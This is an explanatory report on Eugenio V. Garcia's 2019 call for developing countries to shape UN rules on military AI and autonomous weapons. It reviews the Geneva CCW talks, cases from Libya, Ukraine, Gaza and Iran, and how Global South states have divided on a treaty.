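# Eugenio V. Garcia's 2019 call for the Global South to engage on military AI

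## The 2019 paper, its author and the UN talks it addressed

"The militarization of artificial intelligence: a wake-up call for the Global South" is a working paper that the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio V. Garcia circulated in 2019. In it, he urged developing countries to help shape United Nations rules on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), including rules on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. States were already discussing such weapons in Geneva, under a procedure that lets any state block a decision.

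Searches by title, including on SSRN and ResearchGate, two sites where scholars post working papers, found no copy of the 2019 paper. Its exact date, its length, where it first appeared and any later formal publication remain unconfirmed. Garcia (2025) set out a view of technology diplomacy for developing countries in *Technology for Whom and for What?*, citing three of his earlier pieces but not this one. Two Brazilian law students, Zaidan and Cunha (2022), in *Existe um direito do Estado à segurança?*, relied on a different Garcia paper, "The Technological Leap of AI and the Global South", which he posted on SSRN in 2022 and which a reader could easily mistake for the 2019 paper.

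This report therefore relies on two companion texts for much of the argument. In *AI & Global Governance*, a post of 21 August 2019 for the research centre of the United Nations University, Garcia (2019) described the weapons and the state of the Geneva talks. His later essay *Killed by Algorithms*, written for the strategic studies group Beyond the Horizon, deals more directly with the danger to poor countries. The essay is undated, but Garcia cites a source from March 2021 in it, so he finished it well over a year after the working paper. Any idea that appears only in the essay may have come to him after he wrote the paper.

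The August post is the more reliable guide to his thinking in 2019, and its last lines come close to the working paper's title. Garcia wrote that military AI would keep advancing, seemingly out of sight of the public, particularly people in the Global South. He argued that all states needed to join the discussion if they wanted a say in where the technology was going.

### Garcia's career

Garcia came to military AI from UN diplomacy more than from arms control. His UN biography lists postings in London, Mexico City and Asunción, followed by one at Brazil's UN mission in New York. When Brazil sat on the Security Council in 2010 and 2011, he was deputy political coordinator of the mission's team for the Council. From 2015 to 2018 he headed the United Nations Division of the foreign ministry in Brasília. He holds a doctorate in the history of international relations from the University of Brasília,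 has taught at Brazil's diplomatic academy, the Rio Branco Institute, and had published seven books by the time the biography appeared.

In 2019 Garcia worked in the office of the President of the UN General Assembly, who presides over the Assembly for one annual session. During the 73rd session, which ended that September, he led the team on peace and security, humanitarian and legal affairs. He stayed on for the 74th as senior adviser on peace and security. Without the paper's exact date, it is unclear which title he held when he circulated it. The United Nations listed his duties for the 74th session as the Security Council, peacekeeping, cybersecurity, the Assembly's Fourth Committee and liaison with the Latin American and Caribbean states. The list does not include the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Both biographies mention AI only as a field of research.

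The August post and the later essay both carry a note that the opinions are his own, so neither should be read as Brazilian policy. His job later moved closer to his research. After a posting in Conakry, Guinea, where he wrote *Killed by Algorithms*, he became deputy consul general in San Francisco and head of science, technology and innovation there, according to CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute. By 2025 he was in the foreign ministry's department for science, technology, innovation and intellectual property.

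### The terms of the debate

The Global South is a political grouping of the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Pacific. It has no common government, and its members often want different things. Garcia acknowledged this in 2025, calling it "neither a homogeneous group nor a single, unified voice in world affairs". He kept the term because he thought it expressed concerns that developing countries share.

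Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces, from supply planning to missiles. Most of the argument over UN rules concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. UN documents call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides on the attack.

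Decision-support software sorts through drone video, marks a vehicle as a probable target and perhaps ranks it against others. An officer looks at the result and decides whether to order an attack. Project Maven, a US programme that Zaidan and Cunha describe as using machine learning on drone footage to identify targets, works this way. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes earlier and is more general. The officer sends the weapon to an area with some description of what counts as a target, and the weapon's sensors and software find a match and attack it without anyone approving that particular vehicle.

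The difference also determines what diplomats may discuss, because the Geneva group's mandate covers autonomous weapons and excludes most decision-support software. Garcia's title refers to the "militarization of artificial intelligence", a much broader subject than that of the talks he wanted developing countries to influence.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with either technology. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. These rules rest on a more general principle in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Garcia quotes in *Killed by Algorithms*: the right of the warring parties to choose their methods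 of warfare "is not unlimited".

In the August post Garcia doubted that a machine could understand enough of a real situation to apply these rules, because doing so "usually implies a broader political judgement". His doubt involves two objections. The first is that software may not be able to recognise a civilian, which is an engineering question, and an answer from 2019 may not hold for later systems. The second is that nobody should leave it to software to weigh civilian lives against a military gain. That is a question about responsibility, which better sensors do not answer. Beyond the Horizon's essay shows that Garcia held the second objection independently of the first, since he would have opposed handing moral judgments to software even if AI one day became a moral agent.

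Critics of autonomous weapons want to preserve what is usually called meaningful human control, a proposed requirement that people keep real influence over the selection and attack of targets. "Meaningful" could require a person to approve every strike, to supervise several weapons and be able to stop them, or only to set limits before launch, and a government can endorse the phrase without choosing among these. Garcia raised a case where the choice matters, asking how an operator would recall a weapon if a commander wanted to abort an attack after launch. He thought this would possibly depend on having a human "in the loop", meaning a person whose decision is part of the weapon's operation. A rule satisfied by limits set in advance would not guarantee that a human was in the loop.

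### The Geneva talks as they stood in 2019

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of government delegations, first met on the subject in 2017.

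According to Garcia, the talks had made slow progress by August 2019. Delegations disagreed about definitions, method and how far any negotiation should go, and they had not agreed on which autonomous weapons to prohibit, if any. The definition mattered because a treaty can only restrict what it describes. Defining autonomous weapons as machines that learn and set their own goals would exclude nearly everything in existing arsenals, while a broad definition might include missile defences that navies have used for decades.

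Governments at the talks did agree on a few points, though none required them to give up a weapon they wanted. They agreed that autonomous weapons had to comply with international humanitarian law. They also agreed that rules on weapons should not hold back civilian AI, which often uses the same technology, and that the group should examine its options without prejudging the outcome.

Garcia reported that most countries favoured meaningful human control, while the advanced military powers were wary of severe restrictions. The CCW works by consensus, so individual states can block any decision, as the Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* explains. Under majority voting, the larger camp might have opened treaty negotiations despite the objections. Small countries formally have the same power to block a text as large ones, but a veto can only preserve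 the existing situation, and in 2019 no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. That suited the states building them, and the veto was of little use to a developing country that wanted a new rule.

Garcia saw several ways the process could go. The group could continue its deliberations and put off any commitment. All or some states could issue a political declaration, or compile a code of conduct with rules and principles for autonomous weapons. Or states could give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty or protocol, legally binding on those that join it, to secure meaningful human control over the critical functions of these weapons. Only a treaty or protocol would create new legal duties, and it needed the agreement of the governments most reluctant to accept them.

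Timing was also in dispute. Campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban before the weapons spread. Others preferred a moratorium, which would pause deployment so that governments could see how the technology was developing. Garcia set out both positions in the August post without choosing between them. He took some encouragement from the history of chemical weapons, which armies had used in war and most of the world now condemns, because it showed that governments can change their minds about what their interests require. The precedent is mixed for anyone hoping for rules in advance, since the stigma came after the weapons had been used on a large scale.

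Some states of the Global South were already active in the Geneva talks before Garcia's post. In an article accepted for publication in April 2019, months earlier, the political scientist Bode (2019) noted that a growing number of them took an active part in the CCW debate and expressly supported a preventive ban on fully autonomous systems. She found this remarkable because few developing countries had traditionally been prominent in UN disarmament forums, partly for lack of money. Garcia's call therefore makes most sense as an appeal for more states to join those already active. There was room for more, since, as the Arms Control Association points out, not every state of the Global South belongs to the experts group.

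### The UN workshop report with nearly the same title

In August 2019 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) also held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York with two American policy institutes, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and the Stimson Center. The Swiss government helped fund the project. The resulting publication, *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, is easy to confuse with Garcia's paper because it shares the first half of his title, but the two are separate documents. Garcia is not among the discussion paper writers thanked in the foreword, and no known source connects his paper with the workshop.

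The paper's cover is dated August 2019, but the paper was published in 2020. The cover date is evidently that of the workshop, since one endnote says the author consulted a web page in November 2019. UNODA's *New Paper* (2020) announced the publication on 3 June, and a page from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 2 June.

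The participants came from governments, industry, universities and research institutes, and they took a broader view than the Geneva group. Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center, who wrote the summary, reports that they carefully separated machine-assisted decisions from machine autonomy. They also gave reasons to worry about machine-assisted decisions. Complex systems are hard to understand, so users may simply trust them and become less likely to notice errors. Decision makers may also reject information that contradicts or surprises them, and they have less time to check anything if they fear that an enemy will act faster. In these conditions, an officer can keep the formal power to decide but exercise very little of it, which makes the line between decision support and autonomy less firm than the definitions suggest.

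The participants were unsure how armed forces would use AI, whether existing law covered the problems and which forum should deal with them. Some doubted that current international law was sufficient. All of them thought the discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons was underdeveloped, which lends some support to Garcia's choice of the broader subject.

The mood was calmer than a "wake-up call" implies. Participants warned against alarmism and wanted more attention to benefits, such as cheaper logistics and better information for commanders trying to spare civilians. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), apparently the discussion paper by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, is calmer still. It argues that AI will spread through armed forces much as computers and electricity did, and that there is "nothing intrinsically concerning"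 about its militarization.

Wu Jinhuai, another of the workshop's writers, thought automation could lead to fewer wars. According to Jennifer Spindel's introduction to the discussion papers, Wu expected it to make the results of a conflict easier to predict, so that countries would fight only if they knew they would win or had a strong chance of winning. That might well restrain rivals of similar strength. But when one side is far weaker, as with the countries Garcia had in mind, a reliable forecast of victory could just as easily encourage the stronger side to attack.

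## Why Garcia expected developing countries to bear the risk first

Garcia expected people in poor countries to face autonomous weapons before people in the great powers did. He gave his reasons most fully in the essay for Beyond the Horizon, and they amount to an argument in four steps:

1. The gap in military technology between the great powers and the Global South will widen, and few developing countries will be able to catch up.
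2. Weapons that spare the attacker's soldiers lower the political cost of using force.
3. Armed forces will first use such weapons in special operations, proxy wars and counterinsurgency, and not in wars between great powers.
4. People in poor countries will therefore be the first targets.

The August 2019 post contains only parts of this argument, mainly the fear that governments would be more willing to go to war if machines did the killing. The description of the Global South as a "testing ground" comes from the later essay.

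### The technology gap and cheap drones

Garcia asked whether a poor country could still defend itself credibly. In the Beyond the Horizon essay, he acknowledged that some countries have always been stronger than others, but wrote that the difference occasionally grows so large that its effects last, as with the atomic bomb. Governments hesitate to use nuclear weapons because they are so destructive, but he thought military AI would offer commanders an option for every occasion. Zaidan and Cunha add that AI has no equivalent of mutually assured destruction, the expectation that a nuclear war would ruin both sides.

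Garcia wrote in 2025 that poor networks, too little computing power, underfunded schools and the emigration of skilled people make it hard for developing countries to catch up in civilian technology. He thought only a few middle-income countries could carry out a full digital strategy without outside help. Military AI draws on the same engineers and computers. Military spending is also uneven, with the United States, China and Russia accounting for just over half of the world total in 2025, according to a guest post by Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

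However, cheap drones have spread widely. According to Owuamanam, fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than forty have them now, while over sixty-five non-state armed groups have some kind of drone. These are mostly not autonomous weapons, but making them autonomous may not be expensive. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) expect autonomous weapons to spread widely because the software is often free and the engineering skills are common. The chips are ordinary as well. The manufacturer of the V-Bat, an advanced American drone, listed a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second for its autonomous functions. At the time, the threshold for US export controls was 48 times higher.

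Garcia anticipated some of this in the August post, warning that swarms of small drones carrying explosives would be cheap and very hard to stop, and that armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons.

A country that buys drones may still be behind, however, because it also needs intelligence to find targets, air defences to protect its forces and a way to cope with jamming. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the quality of military training data will limit how well autonomous weapons work, and a small army or militia will have little of it. The spread of drones is a stronger objection to Garcia's view of who will do the attacking, because people in poor countries may have as much to fear from a neighbour, a militia or their own government as from a distant great power.

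### When the attacker loses no soldiers

A commander planning an attack normally considers how many of their own soldiers might die. Garcia argued in the Beyond the Horizon essay that if none would, the only deaths left to weigh are the civilian deaths the attacker has already decided are justified.

In an invented example, a government considers intervening in a distant country. Its planners expect the operation to kill 50 of its soldiers and 200 local civilians, and the cabinet refuses because it thinks voters would not accept the soldiers' deaths. The planners later propose the same operation with autonomous weapons, expecting no deaths among their soldiers but still 200 among civilians. The cabinet agrees. The weapons are no more dangerous to civilians than the soldiers would have been, but expected civilian deaths rise from zero to 200 because the operation goes ahead.

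Greater precision might not solve the problem, because the total number of civilian deaths also depends on how many operations a government carries out. Suppose an operation kills 200 civilians with soldiers and 100 with the new weapons. A government that would have intervened once with soldiers kills fewer civilians if it still intervenes once, the same number if it intervenes twice, and 300 if it intervenes three times.

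Simmons-Edler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They expect wars to become more frequent even if autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who chaired the Geneva expert group in its first two years, described the appeal to politicians in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* as the prospect of a war in which "the only risk was mangled metal and fried computers".

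The example leaves some things out. An intervention might stop a massacre, in which case the cabinet's first refusal also led to deaths. Governments worry about money, allies and retaliation as well as casualties. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect opponents who can no longer kill enemy soldiers to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. A government that foresees this will not assume that its own people are safe from the war.

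Remotely piloted drones also already have part of this effect. Their crews sit far from the fighting, so replacing these drones with autonomous ones saves few soldiers' lives. The change would be larger if machines replaced infantry. Garcia's second step is plausible, but it rests on a view of how politicians behave rather than a count of wars that autonomous weapons have made possible.

### Libya and Ukraine

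Garcia thought elite units would be among the first to receive military AI and would use it on covert missions in troubled regions, outside the traditional rules of engagement. He also considered its use in civil wars, proxy wars and urban fighting. Libya in 2020 was close to what he described. The UN-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar, and foreign governments were arming both sides in breach of a UN embargo.

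The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that pro-government forces had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters with drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition, a single-use drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

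The panel's wording does not show that a robot had hunted people on its own for the first time, though some news outlets read it that way. The panel lists ordinary armed drones, the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions together, without specifying which of them carried out any particular attack or saying that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. A weapon that does not require a link to its operator may still have had one. James Vincent of The Verge quoted the panel's phrase "significant casualties" as if it described Haftar's fighters, but the panel used it to describe his Pantsir air defence systems.

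The manufacturer, STM, denied the story, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish system for giving the final order was very clear. Anonymous sources said in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. All of them may have had reasons to play down the weapon's autonomy, although STM's marketing had advertised it.

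The matter is hard to settle. The panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and it relied partly on confidential military sources and social media for this section of its report. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* doubts that anyone could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. Witnesses would not have helped much, since an autonomous drone looks like any other, as UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out.

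Experts also disagreed. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints Vincent's article, which quotes two of them, as part of a teaching case on the law of war. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way, but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. McDonald's position fits the evidence better. Owuamanam goes too far when he writes of Libya that the threshold "has already been stepped over once".

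Libya supports Garcia's view of where new weapons turn up, even though no autonomous killing there has been proven. The panel described the war as a "low-intensity, low-technology conflict" before Turkish equipment changed its course. But the supplier was a regional power, not one of the three giants, and the user was a Libyan government. Drones also did not decide the war by themselves. At the end of 2019, Haftar's aircraft and Wing Loong II drones gave his side control of the air over most of the country. Within months, Turkish frigates and air defence systems had ended that advantage, and electronic jamming had neutralised his drones.

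The war in Ukraine fits Garcia's expectation much less well. Russia and Ukraine are both industrial states with their own arms industries, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues say many advanced AI weapons were first really deployed in that war. By 2024 both armies were using loitering munitions in large numbers. Russia's Lancet, for example, tracks targets autonomously with a computer module from the American company Nvidia. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cite a report that weapons in Ukraine had made lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but they caution that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether forces have used autonomous modes in combat.

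Jamming cuts the connection between a drone and its operator, so an army that faces heavy jamming gains a lot from a weapon that can finish the attack alone. Insurgents rarely have much jamming equipment, and a remotely piloted drone usually works well enough against them. This suggests that armies need autonomy more in a large conventional war than in most of the small wars Garcia worried about. The war in Ukraine does not strictly contradict him, since it is not between two great powers, but it is very different from counterinsurgency.

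Whether Garcia's prediction is right also depends a good deal on what counts as a first use. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, which circles an area and attacks any radar it detects. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The prediction makes most sense if it refers to weapons that target people.

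### Gaza and Iran

The best-known AI systems in the wars in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems, so they are not evidence that autonomous weapons were used there. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system classified people in Gaza as civilians or militants for targeting. They cite a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who raised concerns about how little human oversight the system received. The Israeli military disputed his account and said that such software only assisted its analysts. Humans still approved the strikes, but how carefully they checked the software's suggestions and how many civilians died because of its mistakes remain in dispute.

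The war in Gaza supports Garcia's fear about who military AI would be used against. It is weaker evidence for his point about the political consequences, because Lavender helped produce targets but did not replace soldiers. Israel also sent large ground forces into Gaza and lost soldiers there.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek (November 2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the Maven system helped strike over 1,000 targets in a single day. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India (September 2026), in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, reported that Palantir, the company behind Maven, replied that nothing showed its software to be at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon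 had not released its findings. Maven's role in speeding up the campaign is therefore much clearer than its role, if any, in the deaths at Minab.

Iran is a developing country but not a defenceless one, and the campaign against it was an open and very intense war between states. Garcia was right that a great power would soon use military AI against a country in the Global South, but he had expected this to happen in smaller, less visible wars. When Ukraine is also considered, the evidence supports a weaker claim than his, that people in developing countries have been among the first to face these systems, though not clearly the first.

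### The argument of benevolence

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the machines could protect civilians better than soldiers do, which Garcia called the argument of benevolence. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had serious doubts about this argument but described it fairly in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts.

On this argument, an autonomous weapon only has to do better than the humans who would otherwise decide, and humans at war often behave badly. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can move closer and hold its fire until somebody shoots at it. Its sensors may also detect more than a soldier can. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Heyns noted that if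 such machines did comply with the law better than soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have argued that armies should use guided bombs where they have them.

The case is most convincing where the task is narrow. Heyns thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal standard. He was much less confident about one that must distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes, a typical problem in the urban and irregular wars that concerned Garcia.

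In the Beyond the Horizon essay, Garcia doubted that AI would perform as well as claimed in volatile surroundings, and thought it still needed a lot of improvement. He warned that an enemy could trick the machine into attacking the wrong target, and that biased algorithms could mistake innocent people for fighters. He also argued that people in the Global South may see the claim that these weapons "save lives" as a justification for intervention.

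The replies about unreliability and bias depend on the state of the technology. AI has advanced enormously since Garcia wrote, and his remark about how far it had to go is now the most dated part of the essay. The AI inside weapons may improve more slowly because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, such weapons run on small, low-power chips, with models much smaller than the leading language models. Better data can reduce bias, but someone has to collect it where the weapon will be used. Software trained to recognise fighters in one country may do badly in another where farmers carry rifles.

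Deception is only partly a technical problem, because engineers can fix a weakness once they know about it, but the enemy will keep looking for others. Kallenborn mentioned a study in which changing a single pixel completely changed an image-recognition system's output. Later systems may resist that trick, but a weapon that has passed earlier tests may still fail against new forms of deception.

Garcia's point about intervention gets stronger as the weapons improve, because a government that can honestly promise few civilian deaths will find a war easier to justify. But the same objection applies to guided bombs and any other weapon that makes war look clean. It is also a weak objection to a country using autonomous weapons only to defend its own territory.

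Better technology does not answer Garcia's moral objection either. In the August post he called handing the moral burden of war to machines "a serious renunciation". Heyns argued that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of competence can make it right. But if the weapons did save civilians, refusing them on principle would lead to some deaths that they could have prevented.

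Rešlová's questions for students raise another difficulty. A gunner shelling an enemy position does not choose each person who dies there, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. One possible answer, drawn from the ICRC's 2021 statement, is that the user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the attack, whereas the gunner at least chooses when and where to fire. That difference is real, but it shrinks if the user confines the weapon to a small area for a few minutes.

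### Algorithmic hegemony and the colonial comparison

Garcia ended the Beyond the Horizon essay with a warning about "algorithmic hegemony". He meant that AI could one day make military inequality so great that it would resemble the superiority European powers once had over their colonies.

Owuamanam writes that when troops with Maxim guns fought men with spears and shields in the First Matabele War of 1893, in what is now Zimbabwe, the result was massacres rather than cleaner battles. This is good evidence against the assumption that better weapons make war more humane. It also illustrates Garcia's point about the political consequences for the attacker, because a side with so large an advantage could expect to lose few of its own people.

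The comparison is weaker as a forecast. European empires used their military advantage to occupy land, collect taxes and govern people for decades, and a weapon that kills from a distance does not do these things. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect armies with few soldiers on the ground to face more terrorism and assassination, which suggests such armies would struggle to control a country they had defeated. The colonial powers also did not keep their monopoly on modern weapons everywhere. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, partly with imported rifles.

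Owuamanam himself does not expect the technological gap to last. He predicts that the powerful will have a head start, followed by a "far less governable free-for-all" as the weapons spread. That would endanger poor countries without giving the powerful hegemony.

Domination is more likely to come through dependence on foreign suppliers. Owuamanam notes that Africa gets its arms from the states that are building autonomous weapons, and in Libya the advantage shifted between the two sides depending on what their foreign backers sent. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that Turkey's equipment drove Haftar's forces back in 2020, and that the arrival of MiG-29 and Su-24 aircraft and of air defence systems run by Russian military companies then led to another standoff.

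## Whether developing countries can act as a group at the UN

Countries that cannot match the great powers' weapons can still try to restrict them by law, and Garcia wanted developing countries to try this at the UN. His companion texts contain few detailed proposals. He called on all states to join the discussion early. In the August post, he also wrote that an algorithm alone should not make life-and-death decisions and that states must not transfer their legal responsibilities to machines. In the Beyond the Horizon essay, he added that AI must be available to all countries for peaceful purposes.

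The request about peaceful uses reflects experience with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and forbade its other members to acquire any. Zaidan and Cunha recall that João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former Brazilian foreign minister, saw this as freezing world power. A treaty on military AI that restricted chips or software might similarly hold back a poor country's hospitals and factories.

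Garcia's insistence on human control is a principle more than a policy. A government could accept it and still prefer almost any of the outcomes he mentioned in August 2019:

| Outcome | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Continued talks | Nothing new. It could go on developing, buying and using the weapons while its diplomats met. |
| Political declaration | Keep a public promise. Breaking it would hurt the government's reputation but would not violate a treaty. |
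| Code of conduct | Follow more detailed rules, perhaps on testing or supervision, normally on a voluntary basis. |
| Moratorium | Stop deploying the weapons for a time, then decide again. |
| Ban | Give up the forbidden weapons permanently. |
| Legally binding instrument | Obey whatever rules the text contains, once the state has joined. |

These outcomes overlap because "moratorium" and "ban" describe what states would do, while "declaration", "code" and "treaty" describe how firmly they would commit to it. Governments could declare a moratorium without a treaty, and a treaty could be much milder than a ban. So a developing country that calls for a legally binding instrument still has to say what should be in it.

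Garcia reported all of these options and recommended none. He came closest to choosing one when he advised adopting "regulations if needed". He may have been cautious partly because he was then working for the President of the General Assembly.

Even a strict treaty would directly restrain only the states that joined it. If a small African country ratified a ban and its attacker had not, the attacker could use autonomous weapons without violating the treaty. The ban could still help by stigmatizing the weapons or making them harder to buy. Restricting sales would require the sellers to take part, however, and some of the sellers and likely buyers are in the Global South.

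### Where developing countries disagree

In his November 2024 article for the Arms Control Association, the researcher Alexander Hoppenbrouwers examined whether developing countries share an interest in restricting autonomous weapons. He compared their governments' positions and concluded that a country's own geopolitical situation explained its position better than its membership in the Global South did.

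Small states mostly want strict rules and regularly call for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. A Palestinian delegation warned that AI-powered systems would probably "be tested on populations of the Global South", a fear Garcia shares. Support for a complete ban was narrower, at least in 2020. Zaidan and Cunha, citing Garcia's 2022 paper, report that only 30 of the 97 countries in a Human Rights Watch survey had called for one. Even if all 30 were developing countries, they would be a minority of the Global South.

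India considers existing international law sufficient and is investing in military AI. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025) reports that the Indian government listed 75 priority projects for AI in defence in 2022, and that the army has deployed over 140 AI-based surveillance systems to police the borders with China and Pakistan. In November 2025 India voted for a resolution on military AI in the First Committee, but abstained on two of its paragraphs. It explained that it did not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India, 2025). Garcia had called human rights "of paramount importance" in this debate, so India disagrees with the basis of his case as well as the need for a treaty.

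China supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would exclude those armies are likely to use. Hoppenbrouwers thinks this allows China to sound like the smaller developing countries while avoiding any effective restriction.

Turkey opposes new law and has pointed to possible benefits of AI for decisions in war. It also has a defence industry to protect. Soliman puts its defence exports at $7.1 billion in 2024, including $1.8 billion from the drone maker Baykar. Baykar had signed export agreements with 35 countries for its TB2 armed drone. A treaty could limit what Turkish companies sell next, although the TB2 itself is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

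Pakistan supports legal restrictions because it wants rules that would also restrain India. It is also setting aside money for military AI in case there are no such rules, because it does not want India to have weapons that it lacks. However, these preparations give India another reason to avoid committing to restrictions.

China and Turkey are debatable members of the Global South, since Turkey belongs to NATO and Garcia's essay names China among the great military powers. The group looks more united without them, but India and Pakistan are harder to leave out, because they are developing countries by any usual definition and have about a fifth of the world's people.

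Distance from war explains much of this pattern. Brazil and Mexico, far from the likely battlefields, have joined the small states' criticisms, while governments closer to conflict tend to want the weapons. Palestine is an exception. It may want strict rules because it has little prospect of acquiring such weapons. *Bridging the Gap between the North and South*, an academic study of civilian and military AI, similarly argues that many developing countries seek outright bans to reduce their disadvantage, because they cannot match the technology.

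If that is right, support for a ban could shrink as the weapons become cheaper. Hoppenbrouwers thought developing countries might gradually accept autonomous weapons as their rivals acquired them. This would be a good reason to negotiate early, as Garcia advised, although the positions governments have taken since then are mostly evidence against this prediction.

### The Non-Aligned Movement and the 2023 vote

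Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of 120 mostly developing countries that dates from the Cold War, have disagreed about whether new law is needed, although the movement appears to offer the united front that Garcia's title suggests. In March 2022 Venezuela submitted a working paper to the experts group on the movement's behalf, calling for a legally binding instrument and appealing to morality and ethics. India, a member of the movement, did not think new law was necessary. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that the movement had "not been very active" in the experts group because its members disagreed.

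How the movement drafts its statements helps explain how it could endorse a treaty that some members did not want. A diplomat interviewed for *Strained missions* (Bhila 2024) said that the country in the chair takes most of the text from earlier statements and changes a few things. A joint statement may therefore show only that no member cared enough to renegotiate the old wording.

Governments had to vote individually in November 2023, when the First Committee approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported that 164 states voted in favour. Hoppenbrouwers points out that most of the states voting against or abstaining were from the Global South. Most developing countries nevertheless voted in favour. The UN has 193 members, so at most 29 can have opposed the resolution, abstained or stayed away. Even if all 29 belonged to the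 Non-Aligned Movement, about 90 of its members must have supported the resolution.

A vote in favour committed states to little, since the resolution called for greater efforts to regulate the weapons but did not require any state to give them up. Still, there has been no visible shift towards opposition. When the First Committee voted in October 2026 on starting negotiations, only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Of the five, only North Korea might count as part of the Global South. Egypt wanted the negotiations to finish within a fixed period.

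Brazil has become more assertive. Zaidan and Cunha note that its 2020 proposal to the experts group named a legally binding instrument as "the ultimate goal". However, other delegations did not always see Brazil as a champion of such an instrument. One diplomat told Bhila that the middle ground offered by Brazil, Mexico and Chile was moving towards voluntary guidelines, and wondered whether these countries were interested in defensive autonomous weapons themselves.

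In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts group's draft text. A year later, over 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By November 2026 Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among seven countries leading the push for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

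The other four were Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, so this was not a Global South bloc. The only working paper to mention the "digital divide" at the experts group's 2024 session also came from a mixed group, of six northern and four southern countries, although poor countries might be expected to speak for themselves on the technology gap. Such alliances count against a single southern position, but not against Garcia's request in the August post that all states take part.

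### Delegations of one

Many developing countries struggle to do even that. According to Bhila, 63 Global South states had not joined the CCW, while every Western state except Andorra had.

Bhila interviewed ten diplomats in Geneva between May and December 2023, four from Africa, three from Asia, two from Latin America and one from the Middle East. He also observed the experts group's meetings from 2022 onwards and reviewed recordings going back to 2017. He used "small" to mean militarily, economically and diplomatically weak, so his sample included an Asian country with 45 million people. Ten anonymous interviews cannot establish how common each problem is, but they probably understate the difficulties, because all ten countries had a mission in Geneva and some small states have none.

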